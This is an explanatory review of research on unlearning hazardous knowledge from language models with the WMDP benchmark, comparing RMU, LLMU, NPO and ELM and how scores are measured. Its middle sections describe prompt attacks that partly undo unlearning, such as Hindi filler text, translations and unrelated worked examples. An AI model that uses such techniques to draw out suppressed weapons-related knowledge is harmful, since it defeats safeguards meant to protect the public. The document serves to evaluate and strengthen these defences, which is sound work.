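# Do language models unlearned on WMDP still answer when the questions are reworded or asked in another format?

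## What does unlearning on WMDP do, and how is its success measured?

Machine unlearning techniques are meant to remove chosen knowledge from a machine-learning model after training. In language models, which write text by predicting one word fragment (a token) after another, the target may be personal data, copyrighted books, or information that could help someone build a weapon. In principle, the cleanest approach is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted texts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat that retrained model as the ideal for unlearning to imitate, but note that producing one usually costs too much. Practical methods instead adjust the internal weights of the finished model (the base model) over a fairly small number of training steps to produce the unlearned model.

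Most unlearning methods use two sets of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains texts on which the model should behave as it did before. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) describe the common approach as minimizing forget loss + λ × retain loss. A loss is a number that shrinks as the model gets closer to what its developers want, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss. Methods differ mainly in their choice of forget loss.

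### The benchmark and its texts

The most popular test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A consortium of academics and technical consultants developed it, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes both the questions and an accompanying unlearning method. The Center for AI Safety announced the first release as having 4,157 questions, so some very early results may refer to a slightly different test.

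WMDP is called a proxy because its questions are meant to track hazardous knowledge without revealing the most sensitive parts. Governments and AI companies were already building tests for dangerous capabilities but kept them private, so outside researchers had nothing to try safeguards on. A public test made of the most dangerous material would have spread the knowledge that safeguards are supposed to contain. To avoid this, the consortium had experts flag any question that looked too revealing, and two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question. The team also assessed the whole set against US export controls with help from outside counsel.

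To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion weights, reached similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence for the proxy, but with only 122 questions the margin of error is about eight points either way. The private questions were also multiple-choice, so the check did not test whether the results hold in other formats.

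The forget set looks quite different from the questions. For biology, it consists of research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, including the papers from which the consortium generated the questions. For cybersecurity, it consists of passages from GitHub, a site that hosts software code and its documentation. Li and colleagues found these passages by keyword search, had a language model grade each one from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and kept those graded 9 or higher. They did no unlearning on chemistry and used the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they were unsure that the safety benefit of unlearning would outweigh the damage to general ability.

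They chose Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also gathered texts on general biology and general computing, the subjects they wanted to protect, but their method worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because training on closely related texts tended to restore the unwanted knowledge.

In its original form, unlearning on WMDP does not train the model on WMDP questions. The model is trained on running text, with no options or answer letters, and then tested on the questions. Li and colleagues chose this separation because they wanted methods that generalize from a limited sample of texts to a whole area of knowledge. The standard test therefore already involves one change of format, and a large fall in the score cannot come from a model that only learned to fail particular questions. The fall is still weaker evidence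 than it would be with unrelated texts, because the papers and questions cover the same facts in much the same technical vocabulary. Not all later experiments keep the separation. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forget set as question-and-answer pairs for the methods that train a model to refuse.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published the benchmark alongside an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU is designed to spoil the activations at one chosen layer for hazardous text only, whereas most training methods adjust a model based on its final output.

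Before training starts, the developers draw a random list of numbers between 0 and 1, as long as the list of activations, and scale it to length one. This is the vector **u**. It stays the same throughout. They also pick a number c, which sets how far out along **u** the target lies. Then they run a passage from the forget set through the model and compute

forget loss = average over tokens t of ‖M(t) − c·**u**‖²

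where M(t) stands for the activations of token t at the chosen layer. The double bars with the square mean squared distance, so the loss is small when every token of the passage has activations close to the same arbitrary point c·**u**. A passage on one pathogen and a passage on another should end up with nearly identical activations. If training ever reached that point exactly, the later layers would have nothing left to work with.

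Taken alone, this would wreck the model. So the developers also run a Wikitext passage through two models, the one in training and a frozen copy of the base model with activations M₀(t), and compute

retain loss = average over tokens t of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

which grows as soon as activations on ordinary text drift from where they used to be. The total is forget loss + α × retain loss. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200, so that a given squared drift on Wikipedia text costs as much as a squared miss 1,200 times as large on the forget set. For the larger models Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B they used c = 300, with α at 350 and 1,600.

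Each training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the total, alternating between biology and cybersecurity passages. The team computed the loss at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B and updated only the blocks in layers 5, 6 and 7 that they assumed store factual knowledge. They tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates.

An earlier version of the method, CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's view of the subject, rather than in a random one. When the team analyzed the method, they found that this direction did not matter. CUT worked because activations on hazardous text became so large that later layers could not process them properly. On Yi-34B, these activations grew sharply after around 200 steps, while activations on harmless biology and computing text stayed close to their old values.

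RMU doesn't instruct the model to refuse or give it examples of better answers, so when someone raises a forget topic, the model mostly writes wrong answers or nonsense. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that pushing the activations towards a random target lowers the model's confidence in every candidate for the next token, so it chooses poorly among them. Fan and colleagues print one sample in which an RMU model responded to a WMDP question with a string of ordinary English words that didn't answer it.

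RMU leaves all the layers after the chosen one unchanged. Li and colleagues infer that because RMU changes only three layers, it may hide knowledge more than it removes it.

Three other methods often appear in tests on WMDP. One is LLMU, introduced in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023). It raises the model's prediction loss on the forget texts, trains it towards randomly mismatched responses, and keeps it close to the base model on normal text. Its developers assume they have no good answers to train the model on, and they count nonsense or blank output as success.

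Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each text to be forgotten as a dispreferred answer and lowers its probability relative to the base model. Zhang and colleagues define the loss as the average of (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p and p₀ are the text's probabilities under the new model and the base model, and β is a positive constant. Training with this loss changes the model less once a text has become improbable, whereas simply raising the ordinary loss on the text keeps changing the model until it collapses.

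*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) introduces ELM, which trains a model to match the predictions the base model makes when given a prompt that describes it as a novice in the subject. Other loss terms preserve the model's other knowledge and its fluency. The full method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 29.7 percent.

### From a question to a score

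A harmless question in the WMDP format might ask which planet in the Solar System is the largest, with the options A. Mars, B. Jupiter, C. Venus and D. Mercury. The model receives a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a subject, then the question, the four options on separate lines, and the word "Answer" with a colon. It gets no worked examples, and its next token should be a letter.

There are two common ways to score the model's response. Li and colleagues compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, and count the highest as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Accuracy under this rule is the *letter score*. Suppose the correct answer is B, and an unlearned model gives a 95 percent probability to some stray symbol, 0.4 percent to B, and 0.1 percent to each of A, C and D. The model would write junk if it were generating text freely,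 but the letter score marks it correct because B is the most probable of the four letters.

The other way is to let the model write a response and then look for an answer letter in it. The *output score* is the model's accuracy over all questions under this rule, with refusals and gibberish counted as wrong. The model with the stray symbol gets no point for the Jupiter question. The *answered share* is the fraction of questions for which a model writes a valid letter, right or wrong.

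These measures have different chance levels. The letter score forces a choice among four options on every question, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The output score gives no credit for gibberish, so its chance level is 25 percent multiplied by the share of questions the model answers. A model that guesses randomly on 40 percent of the questions and writes gibberish on the rest scores about 10 percent, and one that writes only gibberish scores zero.

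This matters because an output score well under 25 percent looks like very thorough forgetting and may be nothing of the kind. Imagine two models, each taking the same 100 questions about planets:

| | Questions answered | Correct | Output score | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 56 | 14 | 14% | 25% |
| Model that seldom answers | 20 | 14 | 14% | 70% |

The two models have identical output scores, even though one shows no knowledge of planets and the other clearly has some but rarely gives an answer letter.

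Something close to this happens with real models. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report accuracy over all questions (the output score) and accuracy on the questions a model answered. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of questions answered. On the biology questions, the base Zephyr-7B answered nearly every question and got 66 percent right. After LLMU, the output score was 18.5 percent, but the model answered only about 27 percent of the questions and got 69 percent of those right, slightly better than before unlearning. After RMU, the output score was 14.6 percent, and the model answered about 37 percent of the questions and got 39 percent of those right. Blind guessing on that share of questions would have produced an output score of about 9 percent.

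The model's accuracy on the questions it answers may be higher than it would be on the rest, because the questions it still answers with a letter may be the easy ones or those least like the forget set.

That experiment used the RMU model released by Li and colleagues, who measured its accuracy at 31.2 percent by letter score, but the same weights scored only 15 percent under the other rule. Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring, although the prompts also differed a little because Doshi and Stickland left out the subject's name after finding that it made refusals more likely. They also tuned their own unlearned models until accuracy fell below 20 percent, a target that blind guessing would almost never meet on the letter score.

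There is a reasonable case for using the letter score as the default. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who uses the model through a company's interface and receives both its text and its token scores. That attacker could pick the highest-scoring letter even if the written answer were nonsense. For someone who sees only text, the output score better reflects what using the model is like, but it doesn't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it but doesn't give an answer.

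### The original results

Li and colleagues tested RMU on models that were strong for their size in early 2024 but are now mainly of historical interest. To see what else the models had lost, they also ran MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies in conversation. The WMDP and MMLU figures below are letter scores in percent.

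| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| After LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 44.7 | 1.00 |

RMU removed about five sixths of the model's margin above chance in both biology and cybersecurity, and lowered its MMLU score by one point. The chemistry score did not change, which rules out the explanation that RMU had broken the model's ability to handle four-option questions. Results on the larger models were similar. Yi-34B fell from 75.3 to 30.7 percent on biology, and Mixtral-8x7B fell from 74.8 to 34.0 percent. Their MMLU scores fell by two points and one point, respectively.

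These scores are near chance, but not at chance. About 95 percent of the time, guessing on 1,273 questions would produce a score between about 22.5 and 27.5 percent, and 31.2 is well outside that range. The excess might come from leftover hazardous knowledge, general biology that helps to rule out implausible options, or questions whose options give the answer away.

RMU's damage was less selective than the overall MMLU score suggests. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent on MMLU's virology questions and from 65.0 to 45.0 percent on computer security. It fell five points on college biology and one on college computer science. Much of what RMU removed was introductory material useful to students. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method unlearns too much, and point to the use of Wikitext as the retain set, which does not separate ordinary virology from the dangerous part.

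In the LLMU row, the model's conversation grade fell from 7.33 to 1.00, but it still picked the right letter on almost 60 percent of the biology questions. A model can therefore lose nearly all ability to hold a conversation and keep most of its letter score. This fits the high accuracy that Doshi and Stickland later found on the few questions their own LLMU model answered. The letter score at least reveals this kind of failure, whereas an output score alone would have made the method look good.

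Besides measuring the letter score, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to pick the correct option from the unlearned model's activations. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The probe did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and they concluded that RMU does more than mask the information. That conclusion seems a little strong, because the activations came from the same questions in the same format as the letter score, which is where RMU should have scrambled them. The probe cannot show what the model would do with a differently worded input.

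Researchers have kept the test largely as it was. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses the WMDP texts as the forget set, Wikitext as the retain set and accuracy on the questions as the measure of forgetting, and one of its two models is still Zephyr-7B. RMU's results vary a good deal with the model and the tuning. Fan and colleagues got Llama-3-8B-Instruct down to 27 percent on WMDP, with 60 percent left on MMLU. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) applied unlearning to biology, cybersecurity and chemistry one after another. They report 29 percent on biology for the same model, but its MMLU score fell from 61 to 26 percent. Since the model lost much of its general ability, the low WMDP score is hardly evidence that it forgot the hazardous material in particular. On Qwen3-14B, RMU lowered biology accuracy from 80 to 46 percent, still well above chance.

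Even the good results are ambiguous, because models in quite different conditions can get almost the same score, and more careful tuning would not fix this. Fan and colleagues compared an NPO model that scored 28 percent on WMDP with their RMU model, which scored 27, and looked at the scores each model gave the four answer letters. NPO had pushed all four letters down to similarly low values, far below the garbled text the model produced instead. RMU had kept the overall pattern closer to that of the base model but changed the ranking of the options.

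A score of about 31 percent on the biology questions doesn't show whether RMU removed the knowledge or only blocked access to it from questions in this format. A Zephyr-7B that had never been trained on the forget set might well get that score, but so might one that still holds the facts in layers RMU didn't alter and fails whenever the input resembles a technical paper on a subject it was meant to unlearn. Rewording the questions couldn't help the first model, but a plainer sentence or a question without options might be enough for the second to answer correctly.

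## Does rewording a multiple-choice question bring the right answers back?

Rewording hardly brings the right answers back in models unlearned with RMU. These models write an answer letter more often when researchers alter the prompt, which can double their output score, but their choices among the four options stay close to guessing. Altered prompts restore more accuracy with some other unlearning methods. Putting an irrelevant Hindi passage before each question brought back about three quarters of the biology accuracy that ELM had removed from Zephyr-7B, and translating the questions into Hindi brought back more than a third of what LLMU had removed from a Llama model.

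Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Doshi and Stickland tested RMU and LLMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the biology and cybersecurity questions. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, used many of the same rewordings to test eight unlearning methods, but only on the biology questions. They also recorded letter scores, which resolve much of what the first study left open.

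### What the researchers changed

Doshi and Stickland describe 25 ways of altering a question. Eleven are translations into languages including French and Telugu. Others turn the question into a poem or a conversation between two people, or replace its technical terms with everyday words. One kind defines placeholders first, so that a question about the largest planet might become "X is the Solar System. Which planet in X is the largest?" Another puts filler text in Latin, English or Hindi before the question, and the remaining versions combine filler with a poem or a conversation.

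They also tried leaving the question unchanged and adding five multiple-choice questions before it, each with its answer letter filled in. These came from an unrelated MMLU subject, such as physics or law, and were meant to encourage the model to reply with a letter when it otherwise might not. Using 17 subjects brought the total to 42 altered prompts.

Most of these versions reword the question but keep the four options in their original technical wording. Only the translations and one of the two jargon-free versions change both. RMU trains a model to scramble its activations on that kind of vocabulary, so the options alone might trigger the scrambling, even if the question is a poem with no jargon. In every version, the model also still has to answer with one of four letters.

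The rewordings themselves may also be flawed. Jang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, write theirs. A machine-written poem can easily drop a detail the answer depends on, which would lower the score of even a model that had never been unlearned. Neither study tabulates the base model's accuracy on the translated questions, so a poor score in Bengali may only mean that Zephyr-7B is weak in Bengali. High scores after rewording are therefore much better evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning than low scores are that it was removed.

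### Where the tenfold rise comes from

Doshi and Stickland report in their abstract that worked examples or simple rewording can raise accuracy more than tenfold. Only one model, Llama after LLMU, improved that much. Its output score on the biology questions rose from 3.0 to 37.4 percent when the questions were in Hindi, and its cybersecurity score rose from 1.0 to 17.8 percent in Farsi. No RMU model came close to a tenfold rise. The largest rise they list for RMU on WMDP is from 10.6 to 24.1 percent, for Zephyr-7B on the cybersecurity questions.

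The paper lists no successful prompt for Llama after RMU. Its table leaves out results where the model was less than 35 percent accurate on the questions it answered, which the paper considers too close to guessing to be useful. Some of the omitted prompts may well have produced higher output scores than the listed ones, just by getting the model to guess more often.

Multiples are a bad way to describe these changes. The LLMU model started at 3 percent because it wrote a valid letter for only about one biology question in twenty. A model with no biology knowledge that picks a random letter on 5 percent of the questions and writes gibberish on the rest would have an output score of 1.25 percent. If a new prompt got it to pick a letter every time, the score would rise twentyfold, to 25 percent, with no gain in knowledge.

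A fairer comparison gives the model a quarter of a point for every question it leaves unanswered, which is what a guess would have earned on average. Jang and colleagues do this in their charts. The result can be called the credited score:

credited score = output score + 25% × (1 − answered share)

After RMU, Zephyr-7B answered about 37 percent of the unaltered biology questions and had an output score of 14.6 percent. Credit for the other 63 percent adds 15.7 points, bringing the total to 30.3 percent.

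The best listed prompt for this model had five worked examples from professional law. It nearly doubled the output score, to 27.4 percent, while accuracy when answering fell to 35.0 percent. The answered share was therefore about 78 percent, and the credited score rose by two and a half points to 32.8 percent.

The table below shows the same calculation for every WMDP case in the study. All figures are percentages. Where an arrow joins two figures, the first is for the unaltered questions and the second is for the best listed prompt. A single figure means that no listed prompt did better than the unaltered questions.

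| Unlearned model and subject | Output score | Answered share | Accuracy when answering | Credited score | Base model's output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr RMU, biology | 14.6 → 27.4 | 37 → 78 | 39.1 → 35.0 | 30 → 33 | 66 |
| Zephyr RMU, cybersecurity | 10.6 → 24.1 | 27 → 65 | 39.8 → 37.3 | 29 → 33 | 42 |
| Llama RMU, biology | 10.8 | 36 | 29.6 | 27 | 71 |
| Llama RMU, cybersecurity | 6.0 | 18 | 33.6 | 27 | 47 |
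| Zephyr LLMU, biology | 18.5 → 22.0 | 27 → 36 | 68.9 → 60.5 | 37 → 38 | 66 |
| Zephyr LLMU, cybersecurity | 14.3 | 22 | 64.2 | 34 | 42 |
| Llama LLMU, biology | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59.4 → 48.6 | 27 → 43 | 71 |
| Llama LLMU, cybersecurity | 1.0 → 17.8 | 2 → 38 | 51.4 → 46.8 | 26 → 33 | 47 |

For RMU on biology, the rise is a small fraction of the 36-point gap between the unlearned and base models. With 1,273 questions, each score has a standard error of just over one point, so the rise could be due to chance, especially because it is the best result from dozens of prompts.

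The cybersecurity result is harder to dismiss. The credited score rose by four points, and RMU had removed only about 14. Picking the best prompt inflates the increase here too, but with nearly 2,000 questions, some real improvement seems likely.

The recovered accuracy need not reflect hazardous knowledge, though. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a small analysis of cybersecurity questions on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. The correct option was the longest one in 52 percent of the 21 questions on which an attack raised the unlearned model's accuracy, compared with 14 percent of the other seven. Seven questions are far too few to prove much, but a model that has started answering again might gain some accuracy just by preferring the longest, most detailed option.

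Translation did bring back some right answers for Llama unlearned with LLMU. With the biology questions in Hindi, the model answered more than three quarters of them and got nearly half of those right, which is better than guessing. Its credited score rose by 16 points, out of the 44 that unlearning appeared to have removed. Translating the cybersecurity questions into Farsi recovered a similar fraction, about eight points out of 21. The true fractions may be larger, because they are measured against the base model's score in English, and the base model would probably also lose some accuracy in Hindi or Farsi.

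The starting score for LLMU is less certain than the final score. A credit of 25 percent assumes that the model could only have guessed at the questions it left unanswered, which may be wrong for LLMU. The LLMU model in the original WMDP experiments could barely hold a conversation but still had a letter score of almost 60 percent on biology. If the Llama model was in a similar state, its letter score was already high on the unaltered English questions, and translating them only got it to write down answers it already favored. Doshi and Stickland do not report letter scores, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. In either case, the output score of 3 percent was a very poor measure of what the model had forgotten.

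The Zephyr LLMU model shows the reverse problem. Rewording barely changed its score, but this doesn't show robust unlearning, because the model was right on well over half of the few questions it answered. Its perplexity on ordinary web text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, also rose from about 8 to about 30,000. A model this damaged probably fails to write answer letters whatever the subject.

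RMU does not always resist prompting this well. In a separate experiment, Doshi and Stickland tried to remove biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set and MMLU's biology subjects as the test. Five worked examples from jurisprudence raised Llama's output score after RMU from 13.6 to 37.6 percent. Here its accuracy when answering also rose, from 34.2 to 42.4 percent. The credited score rose from 29 to 40 percent, against a base of 70, so a prompt containing no biology recovered more than a quarter of the loss. RMU's resistance on WMDP may therefore depend as much on the forget set or the tuning as on the method.

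### What the letter scores add

Jang and colleagues tested the same RMU version of Zephyr-7B, released with the benchmark, and got almost the same results as Doshi and Stickland on the unaltered questions. The model answered 37 percent of the questions and got 38.7 percent of those right, for an output score of 14.3 percent. Its letter score was 30.2 percent, almost exactly the credited score that follows from Doshi and Stickland's numbers.

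The letter score was 38.9 percent on questions where the model's next token was a valid letter and 25.2 percent on questions where it was something else.

That second figure is probably the most useful one in either study. If the RMU model still computed the right answers but didn't output them, the correct letter should have tended to rank above the other three even when the model wrote gibberish. Instead, on nearly two thirds of the questions, it ranked the letters no better than chance. This also justifies giving 25 percent credit for unanswered questions, at least for this model.

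The rewordings changed how often the model answered much more than they changed which letters it favored. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Version of the biology questions | Output score | Answered share | Accuracy when answering | Letter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 14.3 | 37 | 38.7 | 30.2 |
| Conversation | 9.4 | 23 | 41.2 | 28.9 |
| Poem | 13.1 | 30 | 43.7 | 31.1 |
| Technical terms removed | 11.9 | 31 | 38.8 | 29.7 |
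| Hindi filler | 15.4 | 39 | 39.2 | 30.7 |
| Latin filler | 19.3 | 47 | 40.6 | 33.4 |
| Hindi translation (better of two) | 17.6 | 52 | 34.1 | 30.1 |

Across all the altered versions in that table, the output score ranged from 9.4 to 19.3 percent. The letter score ranged from 27.4 to 33.4 percent, and its average was slightly lower than on the unaltered questions. Removing the technical terms didn't help the model, which is evidence against Doshi and Stickland's suggestion that jargon in the question triggers the failure. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the answer options may have kept their jargon.

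Latin filler is the one possible exception. It raised the letter score by about three points in two sets of results for the same model. Both sets use the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The effect was also one point or less on two Llama models after RMU. Even if the effect is real, it restores less than a tenth of what RMU removed.

Worked examples helped in Doshi and Stickland's study, which took them from unrelated subjects, but not in Jang and colleagues' study, which took them from the WMDP biology questions. These results are compatible. RMU presumably scrambles a worked example about dangerous biology just as it scrambles the question, so the model Jang and colleagues tested may never have received a clear demonstration of the format.

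### Hindi filler and ELM

ELM looks as good as RMU on the unaltered questions. Jang and colleagues measured a letter score of 30.2 percent for each on Zephyr-7B. When they put Hindi filler in front of the questions, the ELM model's letter score rose to 57.1 percent and its output score rose to 57.3 percent, against an output score of 66.5 percent for the base model. This is a recovery of knowledge by every measure used so far, because the model answered almost every question and got most of them right.

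The same kind of filler also raised letter scores after ELM on models other than Zephyr, from 29 to 47 percent on Mistral-7B, from 33 to 54 percent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 34 to 59 percent on the base Llama-3-8B. English and Latin filler also raised Zephyr's score, but only to about 40 percent.

This is striking because the question stays in English, with all its technical terms and original options, and the Hindi passage is unrelated to it. Translating the question itself into Hindi left the ELM model at about 29 percent. Zephyr-7B's Hindi may be too weak for it to use the knowledge it has, in which case the translation was not a fair test.

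Jang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the way Hindi text breaks into tokens disrupts the suppression ELM taught the model. A related possibility is that ELM teaches the model to predict like a novice in the contexts its training covers, and a long passage in another script falls outside them. The same Hindi passage made no real difference to the RMU model. RMU acts on each token's activations at an early layer, so it may depend less on what came earlier in the prompt.

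Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, found the same contrast on Zephyr-7B with a broader set of attacks. The strongest attack raised RMU's biology accuracy from 31.7 to 36.4 percent and ELM's from 26.6 to 54.1 percent.

The other methods Jang and colleagues tested behaved more like RMU. The next table gives letter scores for versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the lowest and highest results over ten rewordings. TinyMMLU is a 100-question extract from MMLU, so its scores are rough.

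| Method | Unaltered | Reworded, lowest to highest | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27 | 25–30 | 53 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30 | 25–32 | 50 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28 | 28–31 | 47 |
| Gradient difference | 27 | 25–29 | 46 |
| Representation noising | 25 | 24–27 | 37 |
| Representation rerouting | 32 | 30–33 | 59 |
| PullBack & proJect | 32 | 30–35 | 61 |
| ELM | 33 | 30–55 | 58 |

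A model's score in this table can stay flat under rewording because unlearning damaged its general ability. Representation noising left the model with 37 percent on ordinary academic questions, and a model that weak would fail reworded biology questions whether or not it had forgotten any dangerous material in particular. Jang and colleagues make this point about several of the methods. Representation rerouting and PullBack & proJect have the better results here, since both kept more general ability and their scores still rose very little when the questions were reworded.

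One row of their ELM results seems to contain a copying error. For the unaltered questions on Zephyr-7B, they list an output score of 18.3 percent, an answered share of 94 percent and an accuracy when answering of 30.5 percent. The output score should be the product of the other two figures, but that product is 28.6 percent. The answered share and accuracy, along with the letter scores beside them, are identical to those for the Vietnamese translation. The letter score is reliable because a second table has almost the same value for the unaltered questions, but no such check supports the answered share. If the ELM model was right on about 30 percent of the questions it answered, an output score of 18.3 percent means that it answered only about 60 percent of all the questions.

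This matters because Jang and colleagues contrast RMU, which often fails to write a letter, with ELM, which they say uses the right format about 90 percent of the time. That figure may hold on average over the reworded questions, but it is doubtful for the original ones. The Hindi result doesn't depend on this figure, because the letter score rose as sharply as the output score.

The paper's two sets of ELM results also differ by up to five points on the same kind of prompt. With English filler, for example, the letter score was 39.8 percent in one set and 35.2 percent in the other. A gain of 25 points is far larger than that difference, but gains of three or four points are within it.

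### Why RMU is right more often when it answers

The RMU model scores about 39 percent on the questions it answers, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These questions account for all of its margin above chance on the biology questions, because its preferences on the others are no better than guessing. Jang and colleagues take the 39 percent as a sign that the model retains knowledge even though it produces gibberish.

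A better explanation seems to be that RMU's effect depends on how closely a question resembles the forget set. RMU ruins the model's ability to follow the format and use its knowledge when the resemblance is close, but it may leave the activations mostly intact when the resemblance is loose, so the model can still do both.

If this is right, getting the model to answer more questions should mostly add guesses. Doshi and Stickland's numbers provide a rough check. The worked examples from professional law raised the share of biology questions answered by 41 points and the share answered correctly by 12.8 points. If the model's earlier answers stayed the same, it got about 31 percent of the newly answered questions right. The same calculation for Llama after LLMU gives 48 percent. These are estimates, because the study does not report whether the earlier answers changed, but the difference between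 the methods is large.

Jang and colleagues' results for RMU point the same way. With the poem, the model answered 30 percent of the questions and got about 44 percent of those right. With the Hindi translations, it answered just over half, with accuracies of 31 and 34 percent on those it answered. The comparison is imperfect because translation also makes the questions harder to read.

Selection doesn't show whether the correct answers come from general biology knowledge, options that give the answer away, or hazardous knowledge that RMU missed. Accuracy on the answered questions can't distinguish these sources, and a high value is ambiguous without the letter score on the unanswered questions.

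*Leak@k* (2025) adds a fifth option to the biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer, and counts the option whose full text the model gives the highest probability as its choice. The original model chose the apology 12.4 percent of the time. The RMU model chose it 62.5 percent of the time and spread its other choices almost evenly over the four original options. An NPO model chose the apology 94.2 percent of the time.

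The RMU figure is close to the 63 percent of questions on which Jang and colleagues' model wrote no letter, although the match may be a coincidence. Scrambled activations may simply make a common English sentence more probable than a technical phrase, so the figure does not show that the model recognizes its own ignorance. The result confirms that an RMU model often avoids all four options when it has an alternative, which pulls its output score below 25 percent.

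### Is unlearning a filter?

Doshi and Stickland conclude that RMU and LLMU probably teach a model to filter out harmful questions, and that the information stays in the model. Their main evidence is that further training on unrelated web text restored almost all the lost accuracy. They add that simple prompts can get past the filter.

Jang and colleagues say that the RMU model's accuracy on the questions it answers supports the filter hypothesis. But they also find that letter scores reveal little beyond what output scores do when unanswered questions get credit, and they conclude that formatting problems explain many earlier reports of recovered knowledge.

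One meaning of "filter" is a block at the end of the process, where the model works out the answer but something stops it from writing the letter. If RMU worked this way on WMDP, the correct letter should rank first more often than chance on questions the model leaves unanswered, and a prompt that gets the model to write letters should produce mostly correct ones. Neither happens. Jang and colleagues probed the model's activations and found no trace of the answers either. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a student project, removing the refusal behavior of one RMU-type model did not restore its WMDP accuracy.

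The block could also come early in the model. If the later layers, which RMU leaves unchanged, still store the facts but never receive a usable version of the question, the model never forms an answer to suppress. Its letter score will be near chance on any wording that still triggers the scrambling, and more training could undo the damage quickly. The rewording results fit this account, but they fit complete removal equally well.

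The prompting experiments give little support to Doshi and Stickland's conclusion about RMU, so the case for it depends on their retraining experiment. For LLMU on Llama and for ELM, prompting alone shows that a good part of the knowledge remained. Even ELM does not seem to work by blocking the answer at the final step, since its letter score on the unaltered questions was as low as RMU's. The Hindi filler seems to change the answer the model works out, and therefore the answer it writes.

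There is reason to be careful about extending RMU's good record to other kinds of forget set. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested it on invented facts, such as the biographies of fictional authors. They taught models the facts in one language, removed them in that language, and then asked in others. They also trained matching models that never saw the facts to be removed, which gave them a never-trained reference that WMDP experiments usually lack. Their measure of what remains is

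residual access = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_taught − p_reference)

where each p is the average probability that a model gives to the words of the correct answer. Zero means that the unlearned model is no better than one that never saw the fact, and one means that unlearning achieved nothing.

RMU reduced residual access to about zero in the original language. When both the question and the answer were in another language, about 36 percent remained on average, and only 18 percent of the other languages reached the 90 percent removal that Skow and colleagues used as a standard. Changing the script or wording within one language also affected the results. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned a fictional author's genre using Hindi questions in Roman letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to almost zero for that spelling, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the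 same question in Hindi's usual script. In another example, the answer remained more probable after an English request beginning "Tell me" (0.83) than after a direct question (0.62).

These facts are easier to hide superficially because the models learned and unlearned them from short questions and answers in a single language, so the training could succeed even if its effect was tied to particular wordings. The WMDP forget set consists of long technical documents, and RMU has to disrupt a whole subject to lower the score. This may be why RMU generalizes better to new wordings on WMDP, and also why it removes so much ordinary virology knowledge.

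The measurements also differ. Skow and colleagues scored the probability of the answer's own words, whereas the RMU results on reworded WMDP questions all depend on the model choosing among four letters. A model could assign the right words a higher probability than before and still often choose the wrong letter.

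## Can unlearned models say in free form what they get wrong as multiple choice?

As far as anyone has measured, unlearned models mostly can't give in free form the answers they miss as multiple choice. Without the options, models unlearned with RMU or NPO usually write something wrong or unreadable. There are two partial exceptions. RMU models reveal more when asked the same question many times, and unlearned reasoning models sometimes write reasoning that supports the right option before giving a wrong final answer. Guessing could account for much of both.

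However, a bad free-form score is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. A model needs to know the answer and also write readable sentences about the subject, and unlearning tends to leave it writing nonsense on that subject. After further training, one RMU model picked the right letter almost as often as the base model did but still could not write an answer.

### Turning a four-option question into an open one

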